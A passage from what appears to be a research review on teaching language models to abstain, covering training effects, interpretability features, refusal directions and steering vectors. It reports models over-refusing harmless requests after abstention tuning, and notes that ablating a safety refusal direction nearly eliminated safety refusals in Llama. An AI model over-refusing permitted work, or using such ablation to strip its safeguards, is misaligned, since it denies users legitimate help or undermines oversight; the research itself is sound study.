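| Refusal-aware tuning afterwards | 33.4 | 23.7 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the new training | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Restoring selected weights | 42.6 | 46.2 |

Refusal-aware tuning barely widened the gap in one case and narrowed it by 11 points in the other. Mixing in "I don't know" examples nearly eliminated the gap. This casts some doubt on the similar method in the SEAT experiments, which scored 49 to 81% on questions that all called for abstention.

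The most successful repair was the researchers' own method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, which uses gradients to find neurons that matter for abstention but relatively little for the new task. In the layers where training changed these neurons most, it resets their weights to the original values and then makes a small correction. The repair used 256 examples and lowered HotpotQA accuracy only from 30.7% to 30.3%, while refusal-aware tuning lowered it to 27.1%.

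### Reasoning training

The 24% average fall in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues reported comes from two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (built from Llama 3.3 70B) and s1.1 32B (built from Qwen2.5 32B). Abstention fell even on math and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes, and the models often invented the missing information. Longer reasoning improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' written reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite.

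Song and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. A plausible cause is that the reward usually gives no credit for abstaining.

Newer open models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* tested seven reasoning models with a prompt telling them to abstain if information was missing. All seven were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas instruction-tuned versions were, on average, better at abstaining. The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. A reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

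Reasoning models can depart from the trend when the reward accounts for abstention. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen3-4B's abstention on unanswerable math problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also rose, from 33.7% to 41.2%, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

### Which ordinary training examples affect abstention?

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* traced abstention to individual examples in a general instruction-tuning set. The researchers trained four small models on 64,000 examples and estimated each example's effect with an influence function:

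I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the average log probability of an abstaining response to 300 separate questions, L(z, θ) is the loss on training example z, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula compares gradients, as GRAIT's scores do, but also adjusts for curvature. A positive result predicts that giving the example slightly more weight will increase abstention.

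One example with a positive score is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with an explanation that she is fictional. An example with a negative score is a question about whether two musical works are similar "or not something you know?", answered with a confident comparison.

The researchers selected the 1,600 highest- or lowest-scoring examples, 2.5% of the data, changed them, and retrained the models. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Replacing the examples' responses with abstentions reliably increased abstention on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with eager agreement reduced it. Both replacements had a larger effect than the same change to randomly chosen examples.

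But abstention also rose on answerable questions. When the researchers put abstentions in the lowest-scoring examples, OLMo2-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 46.9% to 63.3%. The published precision and accuracy imply that its rate on answerable ones rose from about 11% to about 25%. Its overall accuracy at telling when to abstain stayed at 70%. The effect was strongest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the 300 questions used for scoring. On questions with missing context, the selected examples had no consistent advantage over random ones.

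### Tuning for abstention before adapting a model

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning follows R-Tuning. They tuned Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on medical exam questions with replacement labels. They then rewarded it with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. About 60% of the answers at the tuning stage were "I don't know", though it is unclear whether this refers to the labels or to the model's responses. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on only 4 to 8% of about 100 test questions, even when abstaining earned 0.1 points. At that setting it was right 46% of the time and wrong 49%, for an average reward of

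0.46 − 0.49 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.025

Abstaining every time would have earned 0.1, so the reward alone can't explain why the model abstained so little.

On math problems, by contrast, abstention followed the reward closely, rising from 5% when the reward for abstaining was −0.95 to 98% when it was +0.25. R-Tuning helped because the untuned model almost never said "I don't know". At a reward of −0.25, reinforcement learning alone produced no abstention, while reinforcement learning after R-Tuning produced an abstention rate of 81%. This fits the explanation that a model must sometimes abstain before a reward can reinforce abstention.

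A developer who tunes for abstention first should therefore expect later training to change the model's abstention, and should measure it again on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Later reinforcement learning should include a reward for abstaining, though the medical results show that this may not be enough. If the later training is supervised, SEAT could use the abstention-tuned model as the reference for its penalty. Shen and colleagues tested only the abstention that chat models already had, so it is unclear how well this would work. Keeping a copy of the abstention-tuned weights would also allow the kind of repair that Shi and colleagues used.

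Doing abstention tuning last would keep the labels up to date with what the model has learned. But this order is not clearly safer, since refusal-aware tuning after the medical training made the model worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

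## What inside the model might abstention training be reusing?

Shi and colleagues' probe showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's abstention without erasing the internal signs that it should abstain. Abstention training may also change little inside the model. Perhaps pretraining already gives a model a signal of whether it recognizes the subject of a question, and abstention training only connects that signal to the words "I don't know".

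This reuse hypothesis would explain how a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior on subjects the examples don't cover. It also implies that abstention would generalize only as widely as the signal that training reuses. If a model has one signal for all kinds of unfamiliar names, training on minor politicians should also make it abstain on obscure songs. But that signal wouldn't help it recognize false premises about familiar things. R-Tuned models also refused most questions with such premises, so if they were reusing something, it was probably broader than a signal for unfamiliar names.

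### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that breaks a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of them:

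x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction in x. Training penalizes the number of nonzero strengths, so only a few directions are active for any one token. Researchers call each direction a latent or a feature, and infer what it represents from the text that activates it.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones. A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a general signal, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature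 with the highest such score.

In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine", while another was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The selection used all four types of entity, so the scores don't show that the feature would work on a fifth. The researchers do, however, give examples from a wider range of types.

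So far this is only a correlation. To test for causation, Ferrando and colleagues manipulated the base model's features in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction to the chat model's activations raised its abstention rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered it slightly. As a control, they added ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength.

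They also changed the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction d, which has length one:

W′ = W − (W dᵀ) d

If a row of W is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the new row is (0, 4). Removing the direction this way greatly reduced abstention. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction than the results of adding it, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and such a large change can produce behavior that never arises naturally. But the random features are a control only for the additions, not for the removal. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

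The unknown-entity feature may cause abstention indirectly, by making recall fail, rather than through a later layer that responds to the feature itself. When the model recalls a fact, some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the fact from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was familiar.

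The features also had a small effect on the model's stated confidence. The researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, much like the follow-up question in R-Tuning's padding method. The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature when the question was about a known entity made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

### A default tendency to decline

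Recognition might also switch abstention off. In their review of earlier work, Itai and colleagues describe a circuit that leads the model to decline by default unless features for known entities suppress it.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Asked the same thing in a chat, it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Researchers traced how features activated or inhibited one another as the model began its apology. They found a group of "can't answer" features that receive input from features active in any chat, so the model's default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball".

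The researchers then changed the features, using the Batkin and Jordan questions as a matched pair. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, whereas strengthening a similar feature was enough to make Gemma decline. The researchers also had to use strong interventions compared with the features' normal activity. They studied individual prompts, so there is no abstention rate to compare with Gemma's.

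If models do have such a default, abstention training could strengthen it without improving recognition. Suppose a model declines whenever a question's familiarity score is below the strength of its default. It can answer three questions with scores of 8, 6 and 4, and can't answer three others with scores of 5, 3 and 1. With a default of 2, it declines only one of the questions it can't answer. Raising the default to 5.5 makes it decline all three, along with one it could have answered. The model now abstains much more usefully, even though its familiarity scores haven't changed.

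Now suppose a new dataset words its questions in a less familiar way, which lowers every score by 2. With the default still at 5.5, the model declines all three questions it can't answer and two of the three it can. Similarly, the Llama 3 model that An and Xu trained on ParaRel declined about the same share of the unknown questions on new datasets but many more of the known ones. This match doesn't prove the explanation, because An and Xu didn't measure familiarity inside the model.

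### How much does abstention share with safety refusal?

A general tendency to decline might also serve safety refusal. Son and colleagues tested this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

| | Calls for declining | Calls for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A fictional character named Zane Carter | The Library of Congress |
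| Safety | A named resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

They ran the prompts through Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also used a version of each model that they had tuned for abstention with CRaFT, which filters out conflicting training questions, and then for safety with FalseReject. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal by comparing the prompts that call for declining with their controls, which call for an answer. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

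Next, they trained a probe to separate safety refusals from their controls and tested it on the knowledge prompts, where it was 80 to 86% accurate. Probes trained on the knowledge prompts were about 95% accurate on that kind of prompt but only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The knowledge probes seem to have relied on cues specific to missing knowledge, such as a fictional name, while the safety probes picked up something common to both kinds of prompt.

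Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal and that later layers specify the reason. They also report that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the shared component, but these figures follow from the cosine similarity between the directions and add no new evidence. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of c, each has a projection of √((1 + c)/2) on the direction midway between them. Even two unrelated directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

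The shared direction may also reflect the content of the prompts. In the phone-number example, both prompts that call for declining name an obscure individual, and both controls name an institution. Because of this difference, subtracting the controls would give two similar directions even if the model had no shared mechanism for declining. To check the effect of the shared templates, Son and colleagues showed that the controls resembled each other more than the declined prompts did. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the declined prompts all differ from their controls in the same way.

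Studies with less closely matched prompts found much less overlap. Itai and colleagues built their knowledge pairs from search questions and their safety pairs from harmful instructions. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions from the two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.19. Random directions in that model typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.19 is a small but real overlap. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found an average similarity of 0.049 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum of 0.183.

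### Adding a direction and removing it

Similar directions and accurate probes show only that the activations contain some information about an upcoming refusal, and that information may be superficial. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) concludes that a probe for abstention was detecting that the model was about to produce this phrase.

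Interventions provide causal evidence. Adding a direction tests whether it can trigger refusal, while removing one tests something different. Son and colleagues added each of their directions to the tuned models, using random directions as a control. Either direction made the models decline more of the control prompts, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, most with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse more requests, including ones it should have accepted. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

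Even a small overlap can produce such effects if the activations are moved far enough. Itai and colleagues moved them 16 units along a direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.19, moving that far along the safety direction also moves the activations about 3 units along the knowledge direction. Subtracting the safety direction made Qwen3-4B invent an actress for a film role it had said it couldn't recall. Random directions had no clear effect on abstention.

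Removing a direction tests whether a behavior depends on it. In the strongest such test by Aaliyan, removing the safety direction cut Llama's safety refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.16, but its abstention rate didn't change significantly (0.82 to 0.88). Llama's abstention therefore didn't depend on the safety direction. Probes and causal tests can also disagree. In the same study, a probe for missing knowledge was 100% accurate on new examples, but removing the corresponding direction had little effect.

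Joad and colleagues got a similar result with other reasons for declining. After they removed the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their capabilities. None of their categories isolates refusals caused by missing facts.

These results are compatible if several separate signals can trigger the same final step of declining. Amplifying any one of them enough would cause refusal, but removing one would leave the others working. Training on "I don't know" could strengthen the link from unfamiliarity to that step, or make the step easier to trigger for any reason.

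### What changes when a model learns to abstain?

If abstention training makes declining easier in general, it should also affect safety refusals. This can be checked with results from Son and colleagues, who applied CRaFT both to the original models and to models already tuned for safety. CRaFT trains models on factual questions and includes no safety training. The table shows the share of requests refused before and after CRaFT. The harmless requests come from XSTest, whose safe prompts are worded to sound dangerous.

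| Requests refused, before → after CRaFT | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, original model | 26% → 60% | 35% → 55% | 83% → 69% |
| Harmless, safety-tuned model | 12% → 75% | 20% → 66% | 80% → 84% |
| Harmful, original model | 21% → 31% | 12% → 24% | 57% → 70% |
| Harmful, safety-tuned model | 65% → 95% | 55% → 95% | 70% → 92% |

Refusals rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is good evidence that CRaFT strengthened a general tendency to decline. In the safety-tuned models, part of the rise for harmless requests may instead have come from CRaFT undoing their FalseReject training, which teaches models to answer such requests. That wouldn't explain why these models also refused harmful requests more often. The low starting refusal rates for harmful requests are odd, though, since the original Llama refused all of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

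The comparison of activations before and after training is less informative. The peak similarity between the knowledge and safety directions fell from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama, from 0.789 to 0.750 in Qwen and from 0.711 to 0.699 in Gemma. The overlap was there before training, so CRaFT didn't create it, whatever it represents. But the tuned models had also been trained on FalseReject, so the changes can't be attributed to abstention training alone. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets of prompts on which all six models, tuned and untuned, already behaved as intended. The comparison therefore leaves out questions that a model answered before training and declined afterwards, which are the ones that matter most here.

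Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that it preserves some signals and rebuilds others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and the base model's version still worked in the tuned model. The direction for safety refusal differed, and the base model's version had limited effect after tuning. Like the truth direction, Ferrando and colleagues' entity feature came from a base model and still worked in the chat version. These results fit the idea that tuning reuses the model's ability to recognize what it knows but largely builds the habit of declining.

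Tuning may also add new ways to detect a gap. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models, to find features specific to a chat model. One is active when the model lacks access to information, another when a user's message leaves something out, and two more when a user states something false. These labels describe what activates the features but don't establish that the features cause abstention. If they do, training on more kinds of unanswerable question could extend abstention to gaps the base model can't detect.

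Instruction tuning can also encourage abstention that has little to do with recognition. Ling and colleagues found that it strengthened a late-layer shift toward "Unknown" in logic problems where that was an option. They think the models had often reached true or false in earlier layers, but their evidence for this is indirect.

None of these experiments tests the reuse hypothesis on a model whose only additional training was for abstention. To run that test, researchers could find the unfamiliarity feature in a model, apply refusal-aware tuning, and then remove the feature. If the model stopped declining unknown questions on new datasets, its abstention there would depend on the feature it had before tuning. If it kept declining both known and unknown questions, the training would mostly have strengthened the tendency to decline.

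## Why does tuned abstention miss confident errors about familiar subjects?

If abstention training mainly links a signal of unfamiliarity to the words "I don't know", a tuned model should still make mistakes about familiar people. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They sorted models' errors by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the subject, then trained models to decline the questions that produced one kind of error at a time.

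### Guesses and false associations

If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it probably has no information about her and is naming a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination.

A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is making a different kind of mistake. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the answer draws on something the model did learn. This is an associated hallucination. (The paper contrasts it with the supposedly correct statement that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught law there, and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

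R-Tuning would put both questions in the unknown set.

### Sorting errors by blocking attention

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The questions covered fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, but not places, because a city, a state or a country could each be a correct answer. The data therefore couldn't have included the Obama or Johnston example.

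For each wrong answer, they ran the model again but blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could not take information from it. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution with the name blocked, and M is their average. Suppose blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.002.

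A hallucination counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its hallucinations were associated.

That share is probably an underestimate, because many correct answers must also fall below their own average. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

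Associated hallucinations were more common for well-known people. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama 3's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among those with the most views, 14% were associated and 34% were unassociated, so most errors about famous people were still unassociated guesses.

### Why associated errors look like correct answers

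When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather information about them at the name, and attention then carries it to the last token of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations followed the same route as correct answers, while much less information flowed from the name in unassociated hallucinations.

This affects the activations at the last token. In the early layers of Llama 3, these activations were similar for prompts of every kind, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because each prompt's activations now carried information about a different person. Among unassociated hallucinations it fell only to about 0.5, because the activations carried little information about the person and still mostly reflected the wording of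 the prompt.

Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a probe can detect. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
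| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Agreement among five sampled answers did no better, scoring 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. R-Tuning-U relies on such agreement, so it will tend to mark associated errors as "sure".

The best probe's score of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the activations do contain some information about whether a recalled answer is right. Cheang and colleagues originally titled their paper *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. The version in the Findings of ACL 2026 turns the title into a question and claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, a weaker claim that the numbers support.

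### Teaching a model to decline each kind

In the tuning experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained one model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They trained a second model in the same way, using 1,000 associated errors instead. Each test set had 200 questions.

After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The difference between the last two rates is well within chance, so where the model could recall something about the person, its refusals did not distinguish questions it had answered wrongly from those it had answered correctly.

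Training a model on associated errors didn't solve the problem. The model declined 33% of new questions of the same kind and 23.5% of the unassociated ones. Associated errors have activations close to those of correct answers, so the training data probably contained many static conflicts.

We can estimate how training on unassociated errors would change the results on the full set of questions by applying the tuned model's refusal rates to the original counts. This assumes that the model gives the same answers as before whenever it doesn't abstain.

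| Llama 3 8B | Before tuning | After tuning (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,470 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 1,330 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,010 |

The share of correct answers would rise from 29% to 51%, but associated errors would go from 16% of all errors to 43%. A user would see far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those left would be confident statements about well-known people.

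These results suggest that the tuned model learned to decline when it recalled little about a subject, and that this carried over to new people, but that it did not learn to decline when what it recalled was wrong.

The tuned model didn't fully use the familiarity signal. At a standard cutoff, the last-token probe flagged 87% of unassociated errors and 7.5% of correct answers, while the tuned model abstained on 82% and 29.5%. Some of the over-refusal therefore came from the tuning, not from a lack of information in the activations.

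### How much did the labeling rule decide in advance?

Errors are labeled "associated" when they depend heavily on the subject's name, so they unsurprisingly resemble correct answers in how attention flows from the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a separate check. When they corrupted the activations at the name, associated errors changed about as much as correct answers did. But information about the person can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, so this check is closely related to the labeling rule.

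The rule probably also favors confident errors, because blocking the name can more easily cause a large shift when the model had put most of its probability on one answer. That would help explain why answer probability failed to detect them.

However, the rule doesn't guarantee the other results. Associated errors could have differed from correct answers in some way unrelated to the use of the name, and a probe or a tuned model could have learned that difference, but neither learned it well.

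The tuning experiment has other limits. It tested two models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short completions about four kinds of fact. The test questions used the same sentence templates as the training data, so the 82% is weak evidence of how the models would do on new kinds of question. Training was also light, with one pass over the data and a version of LoRA. Because associated errors are more varied, a model might need many more than 1,000 examples to learn to decline them.

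### Planted associations in small models

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the attention-based labels by creating false associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0.9, nearly everyone with a given surname might have been born in the same city.

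They trained small models on information about half of these people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about known people and to say "I don't know" about people who hadn't appeared in training. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. The drop in accuracy on known people came almost entirely from the models declining to answer. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

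A likely explanation is that a model memorizes less about individuals when it can rely on a strong surname pattern, which makes known and unknown people harder to tell apart. The unknown people in this experiment were strangers with familiar surnames, so a familiar part of a name can be enough to cause an associated error, even when the model doesn't know the person well.

In the same experiments, when Wang, Dong and colleagues included "I don't know" examples for only some attributes, abstention barely spread to the others, even with no planted associations. A model might learn to decline questions about a stranger's birth city but still invent the university that person attended. These models were trained only on synthetic biographies, so they may have lacked the general signal of unfamiliarity that ordinary pretraining seems to provide.

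### Familiarity and accuracy in larger models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Probes separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. But the smallest model gave five correct answers out of five for only 6 of 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest. Recognizing a name evidently takes a much smaller model than knowing the facts about that person.

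Probes were much less reliable at predicting which famous athletes a model would answer incorrectly about. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, their AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. With so few athletes, choosing the best layer could produce a score above 0.7 by chance, so even the high scores are only suggestive.

Familiarity is still a useful guide to accuracy on average. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), the 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of Polish subjects and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. A rule based on familiarity would remove many errors, but it would miss most of those in the most-viewed tenth, where 32% of answers were wrong.

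The follow-up also included Gemma-4-12B, which declined some questions without extra tuning. Among famous athletes, its activations usually showed lower familiarity for those it declined to answer about than for those it answered about (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the same measure barely predicted which questions it would decline. So familiarity seems to influence abstention in a newer model too, though other things also matter.

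### Does reasoning help?

Cheang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but Wang, Dong and colleagues included two, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, in their tests on SimpleQA. They estimated how strongly the things named in a question were associated with those in the model's answer by counting how often they appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, the models were more confident and answered more consistently, even when they were wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, most methods of detecting errors did little better than chance where the associations were strongest.

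In one example, the question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer was the Association for Computing Machinery, which is strongly associated with computer scientists in general.

Reasoning can help a model recall relevant facts, but it can also introduce false ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) collected 100 reasoned responses to each question and checked the facts in them by web search. Among responses to the same question, those with a false fact in the reasoning were more likely to end in a wrong answer. The false fact may have caused the error, or both may have come from the same failure of recall.

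### When the model has the facts

Models sometimes make confident errors even when they can state every fact they need to answer correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models which of two scientists fitted a description, and separately asked about the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that supported the right one. "Claude-low", a version of Anthropic's Claude, got both facts right in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. The questions were designed to create this conflict, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower.

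Models are not always confident when they make errors about familiar subjects. *HACK* (2025) found that when models hallucinated despite knowing the answer, they were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

Labeling these questions "I don't know" would teach a model to withhold answers it could work out. Finding the misleading association might be a better remedy. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which musician recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model picks Clapton, who did play with the All-Stars, possibly because it associates him strongly with the label.

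Their method finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between the two answers, removes it and has the model answer again. If a misleading association caused an error, the model often gives the correct answer once the keyword is removed. If the original answer was right, the model more often becomes undecided. On questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts, the method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.910.

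The useful information came from how the answer changed when a keyword was missing, which a probe on a single run can't observe directly. Measuring the strength of the keyword's influence would not have been enough, because keywords affected correct answers about as much as wrong ones. The method needs two candidate answers and extra runs of the model, but it can sometimes recover the right answer where tuning could at best produce an abstention.

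## How are abstention steering vectors made, and how far do they carry?

A developer can also use a model's internal signals without changing its weights. The developer first finds a direction in the activations that separates questions the model should decline from questions it should answer, then either measures where each new question falls along that direction or pushes the activations along it. The examples used to find the direction usually come from one narrow source, so how well it works on other kinds of questions is as uncertain as it is for fine-tuning.

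### From examples to a vector

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used questions that come with a passage. They ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 1,200 examples from one dataset, half of them unanswerable from the passage. They recorded the activations h at every layer ℓ and at several token positions p at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the passage and the question but hasn't begun to reply. Each layer and position gives one candidate vector:

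v(ℓ, p) = (mean of h(ℓ, p) over unanswerable examples) − (mean of h(ℓ, p) over answerable examples)

To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the activations on 800 other examples. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so they looked at the probability q of the first token of that word and averaged its log odds:

ψ = average of log(q / (1 − q))

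A probability of 0.9 contributes 2.2 to the average and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.2. The vector with the highest average was selected. For Llama this was always the one from layer 16 of 32 at the last token of the prompt, and for Gemma it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

This criterion rewards abstention even on answerable questions, so a vector that made the model refuse every question would get an excellent score.

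Itai and colleagues found that vectors made from their matched pairs had consistently larger effects than vectors made from unrelated datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, any difference in topic or style between them also goes into the mean difference.

### Detecting and pushing

Three dimensions are enough to show how such a vector works. Suppose two unanswerable questions have activations (5, 2, 2) and (3, 4, 2), and two answerable ones have (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The means are (4, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 1), so

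v = (4, 3, 2) − (2, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 1)

This vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing by 3 gives the direction r = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

The inner product of r with a new question's activations gives a score that can be used to detect unanswerable questions. An answerable question at (3, 1, 1) scores 3, and an unanswerable one at (4, 2, 3) scores 5, so a cutoff of 4 sorts both correctly. Using r this way doesn't change the model.

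Steering with r adds m · r to the activations, which raises every question's score by m. If the model abstains only when the score is above 5.5, it answers both questions without steering.

| | No push | Push of 1 | Push of 3 | Push of 3 only if the score is above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 3, answers | 4, answers | 6, abstains | 3, answers |
| Unanswerable question | 5, answers | 6, abstains | 8, abstains | 8, abstains |

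A constant push can't change the order of the scores, so it works like lowering the model's threshold for abstaining. A small push helps, but a large one makes the model refuse everything. The last column shows conditional steering, which uses the direction first as a detector and then as a push, so it chooses when to abstain only as well as the detector does. A developer with a good detector could replace the answer with a stock phrase, but steering lets the model explain in its own words why it is declining.

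Real models are less regular than this example, because later layers can make the same vector affect different questions differently. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy. For several traits, the vector moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was option A or option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when making the vectors. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually also worked when the instructions changed. The rank correlation between their performance in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B.

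### Detecting missing answers in new datasets

Lavi and colleagues made a direction from each of four datasets and tested each one on all four. Besides SQuAD, they used RepLiQA, whose documents aren't on the web, so the model can't answer from memory. The other two are Natural Questions and MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The unanswerable examples in both of these datasets replace a paragraph the answer depends on with a similar one that doesn't help.

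They compared the direction with a logistic regression classifier that also reads the activations. On the dataset the direction came from, the classifier flagged about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On the other datasets, the classifier's rate fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the direction's by 7.4.

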